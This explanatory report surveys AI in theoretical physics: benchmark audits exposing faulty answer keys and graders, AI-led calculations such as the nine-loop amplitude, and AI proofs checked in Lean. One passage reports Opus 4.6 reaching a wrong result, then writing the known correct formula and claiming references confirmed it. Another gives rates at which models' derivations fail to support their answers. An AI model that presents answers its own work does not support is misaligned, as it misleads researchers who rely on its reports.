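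Sous and his colleagues cite a separate audit in which Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements. Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4 per cent over 16 attempts. The two audits used different models, questions and graders, so their scores are not directly comparable, but in both a leading model scored far above 32 per cent.

### The other benchmarks in the Yale audit

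Sous and his colleagues audited five more benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote new questions for the other two, CMT-Benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and liquids. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many subjects, and the team used its physics questions.

The team ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from all of these except CMT-Benchmark, and the original graders marked 250 of its answers wrong. Physics PhD students then reviewed those 250 answers. They found that the question or its reference answer was at fault in 143 cases, and that the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95. The model had made a real mistake in only 12.

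Some of the faults are easy to see. One question about the angles between stars asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, yet the reference answer was −√2. The right answer is 2 − √2. In another question, about a rope tied around three balls, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit.

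Two reviewers looked at 196 of the answers and agreed on 140, and a third settled the other 56. In 34 of those 56, the first two disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and neither verdict counts against the model. The reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | mean@4 before (%) | mean@4 after (%) | pass@4 after (%) |
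|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 95.9 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 91.4 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 98.0 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 (five attempts) | 87.5 | 94.4 |

All the scores in the table are for GPT-5.6-Sol. In the first four rows, the auditors removed flawed questions that the model had failed but left in any flawed ones it had passed. The recheck of TheoPhysEval has the same weakness, since nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the graders had accepted.

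The effect is largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model's original average was equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. Dividing that by the remaining 116 questions gives 82 per cent (again this reference's calculation), slightly more than the corrected score, so the removals alone could account for the whole rise. Sous and his colleagues reply that the model had often solved a removed question correctly and the reference answer was wrong, but readers have to trust their judgement on the 86 questions.

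The results for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are more convincing because the specialists reviewed every question in their set, whether or not the model had answered it correctly, and repaired flawed questions where they could. They kept 49 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, and the score still rose from 61 to 87 per cent.

### Mistakes that remain

After the corrections, there were 45 questions on the six benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at most once in four attempts. In many of these, its physics was correct but it answered a slightly different question. One question was to find the sum of three symmetry factors, which are whole numbers that appear in the calculation of particle processes. The model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals (1/48, 1/16 and 1/128) instead of the factors themselves.

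It also used correct results where they did not apply. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used the motion of the centre of mass to work out where the fragments land. This works only while all the fragments are in the air, and they can land at different times.

Opus made the same kind of mistake on the vortex problem in TheoPhysEval. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, found more examples in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. They thought existing tests had few questions on the subject. By their count, CritPt has 10 questions on high-energy physics, and TPBench, a 2025 benchmark that runs from undergraduate to research level, has 18. So they wrote QFT-Bench, which has 75 problems at the level of a hard graduate course or early research.

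QFT-Bench tested 39 models, though not GPT-6 Astra. Twelve scored above 95 per cent. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model from September, got all 75 problems right, and Opus 5.5 got 74. Gemini 3.8 Flash also got 74, but it solved 68 per cent of TheoPhysEval with web search. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92 per cent on QFT-Bench but 54 per cent on TheoPhysEval. The conditions were different, but such large gaps suggest that TheoPhysEval is much harder.

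The perfect score also depends on an AI judge. Liu and colleagues first used a program to check whether each answer was algebraically equal to the reference answer, and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 68 per cent on that check alone. Anthropic's Opus 5 then compared the answers the program could not confirm with the reference answers and their worked solutions, and accepted them all. Some check beyond algebraic equality is necessary because correct answers can use different conventions.

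Weaker models often applied the wrong physics. Stronger ones more often slipped in a calculation or replaced the requested result with a more familiar one. The Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, correctly derived a conserved charge in the convention that the problem had specified. It then multiplied the result by a constant to match the usual textbook form, which made it wrong. (A few of the recorded errors were only failures to follow the format. Sonnet 5 lost a point because it did not put a correct answer in a box.)

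Liu and colleagues also had Opus 5 judge the reasoning behind correct answers. On average, the written derivation did not support the result in 7.2 per cent of a model's correct answers. The rate was roughly 20 to 40 per cent for Meta's older Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge of a pair of fields, a number that should depend on a parameter λ. Its algebra gave 2 for every value of λ, but it then wrote down the correct formula, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, and said that many references confirmed it.

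TheoPhysEval graded only final answers, so a score of 49 does not guarantee 49 sound derivations. Opus 4.6 could fall back on a known result because the formula for the central charge is in textbooks. But the answers to the 50 problems were unpublished, and most are numbers that nobody could guess, so a model with a faulty derivation would have had no such result to use.

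## AI as a calculating assistant, and its effect on physicists' work

The agents in TheoPhysEval worked alone, but a physicist who uses one for research usually reads its output, points out what looks wrong and asks it to try again. Chandra and colleagues note that many physicists use agents not only to calculate but also to discuss ideas, search the literature and draft papers.

### What physicists hand over and what comes back

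Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Anthropic's Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, another leading theorist, acknowledged OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI "to do some calculations, search the literature", and that more and more physicists find it helpful for calculations that used to be too long.

Other physicists use AI for very little. *Full-Color Two-loop Four-point Form Factor in N=4 SYM with Global CK-duality*, a particle theory paper from November 2026, states that the physicists did most of the work without AI and used it at the end to help make figures, check and export data files, and polish the text.

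At the other extreme, an agent does the whole calculation. Emre Onur Kahya of Istanbul Technical University wrote in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken 10 hours to redo the core of his PhD thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. Kahya knew the answer, so he could tell whether Claude had reached it. But the model may have seen the thesis or related papers in training, so his account is mainly evidence of the time saved.

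Andreas Karch, who made one of the mistakes in the TheoPhysEval answer key, now keeps agents running day and night. He also sends Astra one of his old papers every day and asks it to look for errors he missed. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. Some of those comments may be false alarms, like many of the errors an AI reported in astrophysics papers in November, but Karch is well placed to judge them because he wrote the papers. OpenAI, which likes to see physicists using its models, gives him an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free.

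Some physicists ask AI for a better method instead of an answer. Wehlen (2026), in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, describes algorithms proposed by language models that speed up calculations of particle collisions. Such proposals are fairly easy to test, since a new algorithm should give the same results as the old one with less work. With Claude's help, Zihan Zhou and his collaborators found a general formula for the "hydrotope", a geometric object connected with water waves. Zhou presented the formula at the Amplitudes 2026 conference in London.

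The Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his colleague Francesco Zamponi used Claude on a problem about jamming, in which loose grains lock together into a solid. The problem had been open for twelve years. Hochwarth (2026), in *Claude hilft Nobelpreisträger, zwölf Jahre altes Physikrätsel zu lösen*, stresses how strictly the two physicists had to check the model's work. Their result was a proof, which a reader can check line by line, whereas a long calculation often leaves the physicist with only a final number and thousands of lines of code.

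### From one supervised model to hundreds of agents

Matthew Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, began by supervising Claude closely. He chose a quantum field theory problem suitable for a second-year graduate student, involving the C-parameter, a number that describes how the debris of a particle collision spreads out. Near one value of the C-parameter, the usual approximation breaks down, and the physicist has to add up an infinite series of large corrections. Claude Opus 4.5 did the calculations, wrote code, ran numerical checks and helped draft the paper. According to dig.watch's *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow*, Schwartz had to supervise it extensively and verify its work repeatedly.

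In *vibe physics*, Schwartz called Claude "impressively capable, but also sloppy enough" that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy. He did not think AI could yet do a research project from start to finish. But he had found a series of prompts that led the model to produce frontier physics, which he said would have been impossible three months earlier.

Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, describes how he later stopped fighting the model and let it look for problems that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. The same kinds of calculation turn up in many sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often correct but of little interest, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to say which questions mattered to them.

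During an interview in October, Schwartz counted 20 sessions open on his computer. Each was using 10 to 20 agents to work on a different problem, Huxiu reports, which makes 200 to 400 agents in total. Nobody can follow that many agents as closely as Schwartz followed the first one, so he has to rely on checks the agents can run themselves, such as doing a calculation in two different ways. The best-documented example of such a check comes from a calculation at Anthropic in August.

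### What a loop is

The calculation began with a challenge from Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who now writes about science. On 7 August he wrote on his blog, 4gravitons, that AI would really start to worry him once it solved one of the big unsolved problems in his old field with the computing power an academic can afford. He named several, including "N=4 super Yang-Mills to nine loops". The idea came from discussions at a June conference, where the physicist Anastasia Volovich proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover".

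His old field studies scattering amplitudes, the formulas that tell physicists how likely a collision is to produce a particular outcome. They can rarely calculate an amplitude exactly, so they build it up from a series of corrections:

A = A₀ + gA₁ + g²A₂ + g³A₃ + …

Here g measures the strength of the force. If g is small, each term matters less than the one before. Physicists draw the contributions to each term as diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and the points where they meet stand for interactions. The term A₃ comes from diagrams with three closed loops, and A₉ from diagrams with nine.

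The number of loops in a diagram is L = I − V + 1, where I is the number of internal lines and V is the number of meeting points. When two electrons repel each other by exchanging one photon, the diagram has one internal line and two meeting points, so L = 0. If they exchange two photons, the diagram has four internal lines (two photons and two stretches of electron) and four meeting points, so L = 1.

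Each loop leaves one momentum undetermined. In relativity, momentum has four components, one for energy and one for each of the three directions in space, and the physicist has to add up the contributions from all their possible values. One loop therefore requires an integral over 4 variables, and nine loops require an integral over 36.

The number of diagrams also rises steeply. For the electron's magnetism, there is 1 diagram at one loop, 7 at two, 72 at three, 891 at four and 12,672 at five. The corrections quickly become tiny. The one-loop correction changes the strength of the electron's magnetism by 0.116 per cent, and the two-loop correction changes it by about 0.0002 per cent. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, but the most precise predictions in particle physics use five. At the London conference, Thomas Gehrmann estimated that predictions for the Large Hadron Collider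 will probably need three loops to be accurate to 1 per cent.

### Why nine loops was possible at all

N=4 super Yang–Mills is a simplified relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. It does not describe the real world, but its many symmetries make it good for trying out new methods. Physicists usually study its "planar" version, which keeps only the diagrams they can draw on a flat sheet without crossing lines. In this version, the simplest interesting amplitude involves six particles. Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and his collaborators extended the calculation of this amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and von Hippel co-authored the five-, six- and seven-loop results.

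They managed this by avoiding the integrals. In a method called the bootstrap, they write down all the functions that could appear in the answer, put an unknown coefficient in front of each, and use physical rules to work out the coefficients. In *Hexagon Functions V* (4gravitons, 2019), von Hippel compared this to a word jumble.

A tiny made-up example shows how it works. Suppose the answer depends on one variable x, which lies between 0 and 1, and must have the form

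f(x) = a ln²x + b ln²(1 − x) + c Li₂(x) + d Li₂(1 − x),

where Li₂(x) = x + x²/4 + x³/9 + … is a function called the dilogarithm. Three rules are enough to find the coefficients:

1. The function must be smooth at x = 1. Neither ln²(1 − x) nor Li₂(x) is smooth there, so b = c = 0.
2. It must stay finite as x approaches 0. Since ln²x grows without limit, a = 0.
3. A simpler calculation has shown that f(x) is close to 1 − x when x is near 1. Li₂(1 − x) behaves in exactly this way, so d = 1.

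The answer is Li₂(1 − x), and finding it required no integration. The six-particle amplitude depends on three variables instead of one, and its functions are related to the dilogarithm but much more complicated. A nine-loop calculation can involve finding more than a million coefficients.

In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he chose this problem because the obstacle seemed to be computing power. He writes that progress in mathematics depends on ideas, and nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it. With the amplitude, researchers knew in principle what to do, but he expected that an AI would need a new technique to avoid a huge amount of computing.

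### What Claude did in a few days

Two physicists at Anthropic took up the challenge with Claude Science, the company's system for researchers, and Fable 5.1, a model released publicly on 1 September. The fullest account is Xinzhiyuan's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), which draws on von Hippel's post and an addendum by Dixon. The physicists stated the problem in one sentence. They then told Claude that they were going to bed and that it should keep working until they told it to stop, reporting its progress every four to six hours.

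Over the next few days, Claude calculated the amplitude in two ways. For the first, it wrote a Python program that applied the bootstrap directly to the six-particle amplitude. The program needed the equivalent of 96 processors for a week, which cost about USD 100.

The second way was the one Dixon's group had used to reach eight loops. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) explains that a relation called antipodal duality connects the six-particle amplitude to a form factor, a simpler quantity that involves only three particles. Claude could therefore find the form factor first and translate it into the amplitude.

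At nine loops, the form factor had 1.85 million unknown coefficients, and the equations did not fit in the computer's memory. A complete table of them would take about 27 terabytes at eight bytes per entry, although most entries in such tables are zero. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer in advance. Together with symmetry, this reduced the unknowns to 76,000, and a complete table to 46 gigabytes. Claude then solved the equations in whole numbers, which avoided rounding errors, and could repeat the arithmetic with different large prime numbers as a check. For one slice of the possible values of the variables, the translated result has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion for the eight-loop result.

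Dixon and his collaborators had developed the methods, and people had chosen the problem. Claude wrote all the code, organised the calculation and found a way round the shortage of memory.

### How physicists checked the result

The first check was to compare the two calculations. Zhang (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that they agreed on all of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. A programming mistake in either calculation would almost certainly have made the results differ. But the same model did both, using theory from the same group of papers, so a mistake in that theory could have affected both.

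Anthropic then sent the result to Dixon, who received it on 1 September. He spent two weeks checking it and confirmed that it was correct. He was well prepared because his team was already training a small AI model to predict results at higher loops and had built tools to test its predictions. Dixon said Claude's result also supported his group's earlier work.

A group in Beijing also reached nine loops, and published first. Song He of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues released data for the amplitude from two loops up on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. They had designed the calculation themselves and used GPT-6 to work out some of the constraints. Von Hippel says that they got most of the result with much less help from AI. Anthropic's files are also public, so other physicists can compare the two results, and they have started to use both. *Antipodal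 Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026), a paper from October, cites the Beijing data and lists Claude as the author of Anthropic's result.

The claim that Claude worked almost without supervision rests more on trust. In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), von Hippel says he has not seen the logs. Anthropic paid him for the time he spent on the post, though he says the opinions are his own and the company could only propose light edits. He believes Anthropic's account, partly because the model is public and other physicists will soon find out if the company exaggerated.

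Each of the two calculations cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and von Hippel estimates that at least 90 per cent of that went on running Claude. He had wrongly expected computing power to be the main obstacle. The method was "a clear recipe" set out over several papers, and the hard part was carrying it out without a mistake. He doubts that Anthropic could have done this six months earlier. He now thinks that when a physicist is stuck on a problem that an expert from another field or a better programmer could solve, AI can probably solve it too.

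### More papers and more secrecy

Physicists post most new papers on arXiv, a public website, before a journal publishes them. Its high-energy theory section received about 30 per cent more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, annual growth had never exceeded 8 per cent. These figures, from Huxiu's retelling of Kagan-Kans's article, do not show how many of the extra papers involved AI, but no other change in the field that year seems big enough to explain the increase.

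TheoPhysEval suggests one way AI could have produced them. Chandra and colleagues note that researchers sometimes write "incremental papers" by changing the parameters of a published calculation, which is also how many contributors made the test problems. Agents can now do this cheaply, so little stops a researcher from publishing many small variations. AI also speeds up making figures and writing, even for physicists who do the calculations themselves.

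Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are poorly written but that their science is probably solid. Nobody has time to check whether it is. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compares the volume of papers to an endless buffet, where people can digest only so much even if every dish is excellent.

Physicists have also become more guarded. Karch says that anyone who hears an idea can immediately set an agent to work on it, so people who think they have a big idea will keep it to themselves. Dixon's group had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, and Anthropic got there within a month of von Hippel's post. Kyle Cranmer, who works with Dixon, wrote that he was still taking in that Anthropic had beaten them to it, and wished their group had had the time and resources to put into the problem. Von Hippel had assumed that the company would talk to the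 researchers before it tried the problem, not afterwards. He has since asked it to talk to the researchers first if it attempts any others on his list.

Janna Levin's refusal to describe her unfinished work seems reasonable. She told *The New York Times* that she feels urgency and wants people to know she finished before AI arrived. Some of her colleagues avoid AI altogether because they do not want to train it by accident. Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. One of her objections, reported in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), is that companies train language models on other people's writing without proper credit. She is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society.

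Michael Brenner, a Harvard physicist who also works at Google, which sells AI, thinks there has never been a better time to be a physicist and wishes he were a graduate student now. Igor Klebanov's students at Princeton are just as keen, and the article mentions no such connection for them. Klebanov, who has not used AI for long himself, says his students talk to it almost around the clock and are too excited to sleep properly because it is improving so fast.

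### How beginners learn to judge a calculation

Supervisors have often given new graduate students a published calculation to extend. The student learns the literature, practises the techniques and sometimes produces a first original result. Until recently, some of the TheoPhysEval problems would have suited this purpose. Chandra and colleagues now advise against setting such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the calculation, not to get the answer.

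Karch argues that this practice is how physicists learn to think. After enough routine problems, he says, a student suddenly understands the concept behind them, and he does not see how young people can skip it. For example, a student who asks an agent to solve the microbe problem may learn only that the answer is 3.2, and not why the mean and variance are not enough, which they would discover by solving it by hand.

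The opposing argument is that physicists have spent too much time calculating. Einstein, after all, was better known for his thought experiments than for his calculations. An old saying in the field is "shut up and calculate", and Raju hopes AI will give physicists time to stop and think. Daniel Harlow of MIT expects the old way of doing physics to end soon, if it has not already, and is not sad about it.

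But Raju and Harlow learned to calculate before they had agents to do it for them. Schwartz could see where Claude had been sloppy because he had worked on such problems for years. A student who has never struggled through one would find it harder to notice an agent's mistakes. Students can still get some of this training by doing exercises by hand, as they always have in their courses, but they lose the chance to make a name for themselves with a modest calculation that nobody else has done. The agents are so new that nobody yet knows whether students who rely on them will develop worse judgement.

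Raju, whose career began after the International Physics Olympiad brought out his talent for solving problems, has stopped taking doctoral students until he has a clearer idea of what they will face. He expects people to do the thinking and AI the calculating for at least a few more months, and does not know what will happen after that. Some students earn USD 80 to 100 an hour writing problems for companies that supply AI training data. Karch calls this good extra money, but notes that it is not a career and does not come with health insurance.

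### Who can afford the computing

For small problems, agents may make physics more equal. A theorist at a university with few specialists can now buy, for a few dollars, a calculation that used to require an expert nearby. Even the nine-loop calculation was cheap by the standards of most research, and cost less than the annual travel budget in grants von Hippel has applied for. The direct version of that calculation used about 16,000 processor-hours, while a speaker at the London conference described another calculation in the field that had taken 100,000.

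Chandra and colleagues expect harder problems to cost more, and they worry about who will be able to pay. Von Hippel puts the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution at USD 15 million, far beyond an ordinary theory group's budget. Access already differs widely in everyday use. Schwartz can run hundreds of agents because Anthropic gives him the tokens. When the company asked what he would do with more, he said he did not know and would have to try, and it gave them to him anyway.

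Schwartz and Karch are established professors at well-known American universities, and a company chose to give each of them free access. A student in a poorer department is much less likely to get such an offer. She could use a cheaper open-weight model such as DeepSeek, but it failed almost half of the TheoPhysEval problems, and she would have to work out which of its answers to trust.

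## Results that can be checked by proof

In mathematics, a computer can often check whether an agent's answers are right, which is the main reason AI advanced in mathematics before physics. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Huxiu, says that mathematics and programming each have their own ways to test answers, and that AI training depends on such tests.

### Many attempts and one checker

An AI system makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker tests each one, and the system keeps those that pass. Developers also use this loop to train models, by rewarding a model for attempts that pass so that it gradually makes more like them.

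Suppose that one attempt in 100 succeeds and that the attempts are independent, so the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95 per cent. A reliable checker will find the successful attempt, however bad the others are. Without a checker, a researcher has 300 papers of which about three are right, and no way to tell which. If an expert needed a day for each paper, reading them all would take more than a working year.

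The checker has to be very reliable. If it wrongly passed one bad paper in 100, it would let through about three of the 297 bad ones, and half of the papers it accepted would be wrong.

Independence is a strong assumption, because attempts by the same model share its gaps and habits. In the extreme case, a model might always solve one problem in 100 and never solve the other 99. A single attempt at a randomly chosen problem would still succeed 1 per cent of the time, but 300 attempts at that problem would do no better than one. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so 95 per cent is optimistic.

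OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding ten solutions cost roughly USD 2,000 in tokens. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a formal proof of each.

### What a computer checks in a formal proof

Mathematicians usually leave out steps of a proof that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and a program such as Lean checks whether each one follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

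But Lean cannot check whether the author wrote down the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the program, gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. At least nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the weak version.

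Reading a formal theorem's statement can take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers that month included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

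Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of OpenAI's ten results. The comparison is often easier for a famous problem, because mathematicians agreed on its wording long ago.

AI systems helped to prove results on two famous problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in the autumn of 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, the official Navier–Stokes question is about a fluid in three-dimensional space that extends indefinitely in all directions. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the formal version of the proof. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills more than 250,000 pages. At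 100 pages a day, it would take almost seven years to read.

A reader can therefore know that a theorem is true without knowing why. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, found the main idea of one of OpenAI's ten papers deep in the text, with no sign that it was important. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he writes that the paper has a Lean proof, but "that doesn't give me any understanding."

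### Does Yang–Mills theory exist?

Some problems in physics are much like problems in mathematics, in that the equations are fixed, the question is precise, and only a proof is missing. The best-known example is the theory that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954. Versions of it describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, which are all the fundamental forces except gravity.

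In Yang–Mills theory, a field A determines the strength of the force through

F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + [A_μ, A_ν],

where the labels μ and ν stand for directions in space and time, ∂ is a rate of change, and [X, Y] means XY − YX. In electromagnetism the components of A are ordinary numbers, so the last term is zero, and two beams of light pass through each other. For the strong nuclear force they are matrices, for which XY and YX can differ. The last term then makes gluons, the particles that carry the force, act on one another.

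Physicists often calculate with the quantum version by replacing space and time with a grid of points and averaging over all possible fields. Mathematicians say the theory "exists" if, as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, these averages settle on definite values that have the properties of a quantum theory. For example, the values must stay the same when we rotate the coordinates and must never lead to negative probabilities.

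In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that a theory much simpler than Yang–Mills theory, with particles that never interact, passes such a test in four dimensions. Mathematicians had failed for decades to handle the interactions in Yang–Mills theory.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap. Empty space has zero energy, and a mass gap means that every other state has an energy of at least some number Δ > 0. Gluons have no mass in the equations, but physicists expect them to clump into particles that do have mass, called glueballs. The lightest glueball would set the size of the gap.

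On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result on the existence part of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The theorem that outside physicists later checked concerns "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. The mass gap part remains open.

### How physicists checked the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about the strong force, chaired the five-member committee for Yang–Mills. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the Clay Institute's description of the problem.

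The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), so the committee began with the Lean version. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) stated in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean version's definitions and theorems with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They put the Lean code online a week later.

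The comparison showed that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem of this kind could fall short if, for example, it proved only that some quantum theory meets the standard conditions, because the theory without interactions meets them too. The committee formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

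Many mathematicians objected that the committee was keeping the proof to itself. Lausson notes in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) that part of the material was still missing after the release of the Lean code. On 25 November the committee published everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed. The committee still thought a short delay was useful, but decided that physicists as a whole should make the rules.

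Some critics also dispute what the result is worth. According to Huxiu, they argue that the official problem description rules out this "weak" kind of existence, and that OpenAI exaggerated by presenting the result as half of a Millennium problem. Lean cannot determine what the prize requires. Matt von Hippel had expected this sort of dispute. In *Yang-Mills Exists* (4 gravitons, 2026), he describes the problem as partly social, because a solver also has to convince people that a particular approach is adequate.

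Most physicists took the news calmly. According to Huxiu, Andreas Karch wrote on social media that the proof only tidied things up for people who are fussy about mathematics, and that no physicist cared. Karch has a point, because physicists had used Yang–Mills theory successfully for decades, with approximations and computer simulations tested against experiments, and nearly all assumed that a consistent theory lay behind these methods. Von Hippel sees one practical use for a proof, which is to give physicists something firmer to appeal to in a controversial case where people doubt the approximations.

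### Two results about black holes

Three weeks after the Yang–Mills announcement, Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) reported that the model Fable 5.2 had settled two questions related to quantum gravity, one requiring a long calculation and the other a proof.

The calculation concerns a transition that Stephen Hawking and Don Page discovered in 1983. In a universe with anti-de Sitter geometry, filled with hot gas, the gas gives way to a black hole above a critical temperature. Physicists can translate this into a quantum theory without gravity, defined on the boundary of the space, and they wanted to know whether the corresponding change in that theory is sudden or gradual.

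A simplified picture shows what the calculation had to decide. Let x measure how far the change has gone, and suppose that the system settles at the value of x that makes a quantity F as small as possible. Near x = 0,

F = ax² + bx⁴ + …,

where a falls as the temperature rises. If b is positive, x stays at zero until a reaches zero and then grows smoothly. Now take b = −2 and add a term x⁶, which gives

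F = ax² − 2x⁴ + x⁶ = x²[(x² − 1)² + a − 1].

For a > 1, F is lowest at x = 0. As soon as a drops below 1, F is lower near x = 1, and the system jumps there. The sign of b therefore determines whether the change is gradual or sudden, but finding that sign in a realistic theory can take an enormous amount of work.

Physicists had set out the necessary calculation in 2003, but nobody finished it for more than 20 years. Huxiu reports that Claude organised copies of itself into a research group whose members worked out each step independently and compared their answers. They found that the change is sudden. Claude had used this kind of check in the nine-loop calculation. It is weaker than a formal proof because copies of one model can make the same mistake.

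The other problem is about a universe with only two dimensions of space. Physicists do not have a complete theory of quantum gravity even for this simple case, but they can study the conditions any such theory must satisfy. Claude looked for the highest possible mass of the lightest black hole.

The method is called the modular bootstrap. It starts from a sum over all the states of the theory, Z(β) = Σ e^(−βE), where E is the energy of a state and β is one divided by the temperature. Consistency requires

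Z(β) = Z(4π²/β).

Differentiating both sides at β = 2π gives Z′(2π) = −Z′(2π), so Z′(2π) = 0, which means that

Σ E e^(−2πE) = 0.

In this theory empty space has negative energy, so the equation requires other states with positive energy to balance it. Those states are black holes. The equation sets no limit on their mass, but taking more derivatives produces further conditions, which no theory can satisfy if its lightest black hole is too heavy.

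Claude borrowed a technique from sphere packing in high-dimensional spaces. It found the exact value of the limit and proved that the limit could not be lower, and Lean verified the proof.

### Nathaniel Craig and the Standard Model on a lattice

A physicist's account of work on lattice chiral fermions shows in more detail who did what. The Standard Model covers all the known elementary particles and every force except gravity, but physicists have never had a complete definition of it. Their usual methods are approximations that work when the forces are weak. A grid, or lattice, would allow a definition without these approximations. Craig (2026) constructed such a definition with GPT-6 Astra in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*.

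The difficulty comes from the weak nuclear force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. A massless particle is left-handed if it spins in the opposite direction to a right-handed screw moving the same way. Physicists call matter particles that the force distinguishes in this way chiral fermions. On a lattice with spacing a, the momentum p in the equations becomes sin(ap)/a, which is close to p for small p but is also zero at p = π/a. The extra zero behaves like an extra particle. With two zeros in each of four dimensions, one particle becomes 2⁴ = 16, and the extra ones remove the difference between left and right.

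Physicists found a way around this in the 1990s, but it required them to choose a phase, an angle that affects how the contributions add up, for every possible arrangement of the force fields. The choices have to vary smoothly and must not depend on how a physicist describes the fields. Martin Lüscher solved this problem for forces like electromagnetism, but it was harder for forces that involve matrices, as in Yang–Mills theory.

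Craig's construction compares the lattice with finer and finer ones. Suppose that the fields change gradually and return to where they started. On the original lattice, the particles' phase comes back multiplied by a factor T₀, and on the finer lattices by T₁, T₂ and so on. The comparisons give the ratios between neighbouring lattices, which multiply to

(T₀/T₁)(T₁/T₂) … (T_(N−1)/T_N) = T₀/T_N.

Craig's paper proves that T_N approaches 1 as the lattices get finer. The product therefore approaches T₀, the factor needed to correct the phase on the original lattice.

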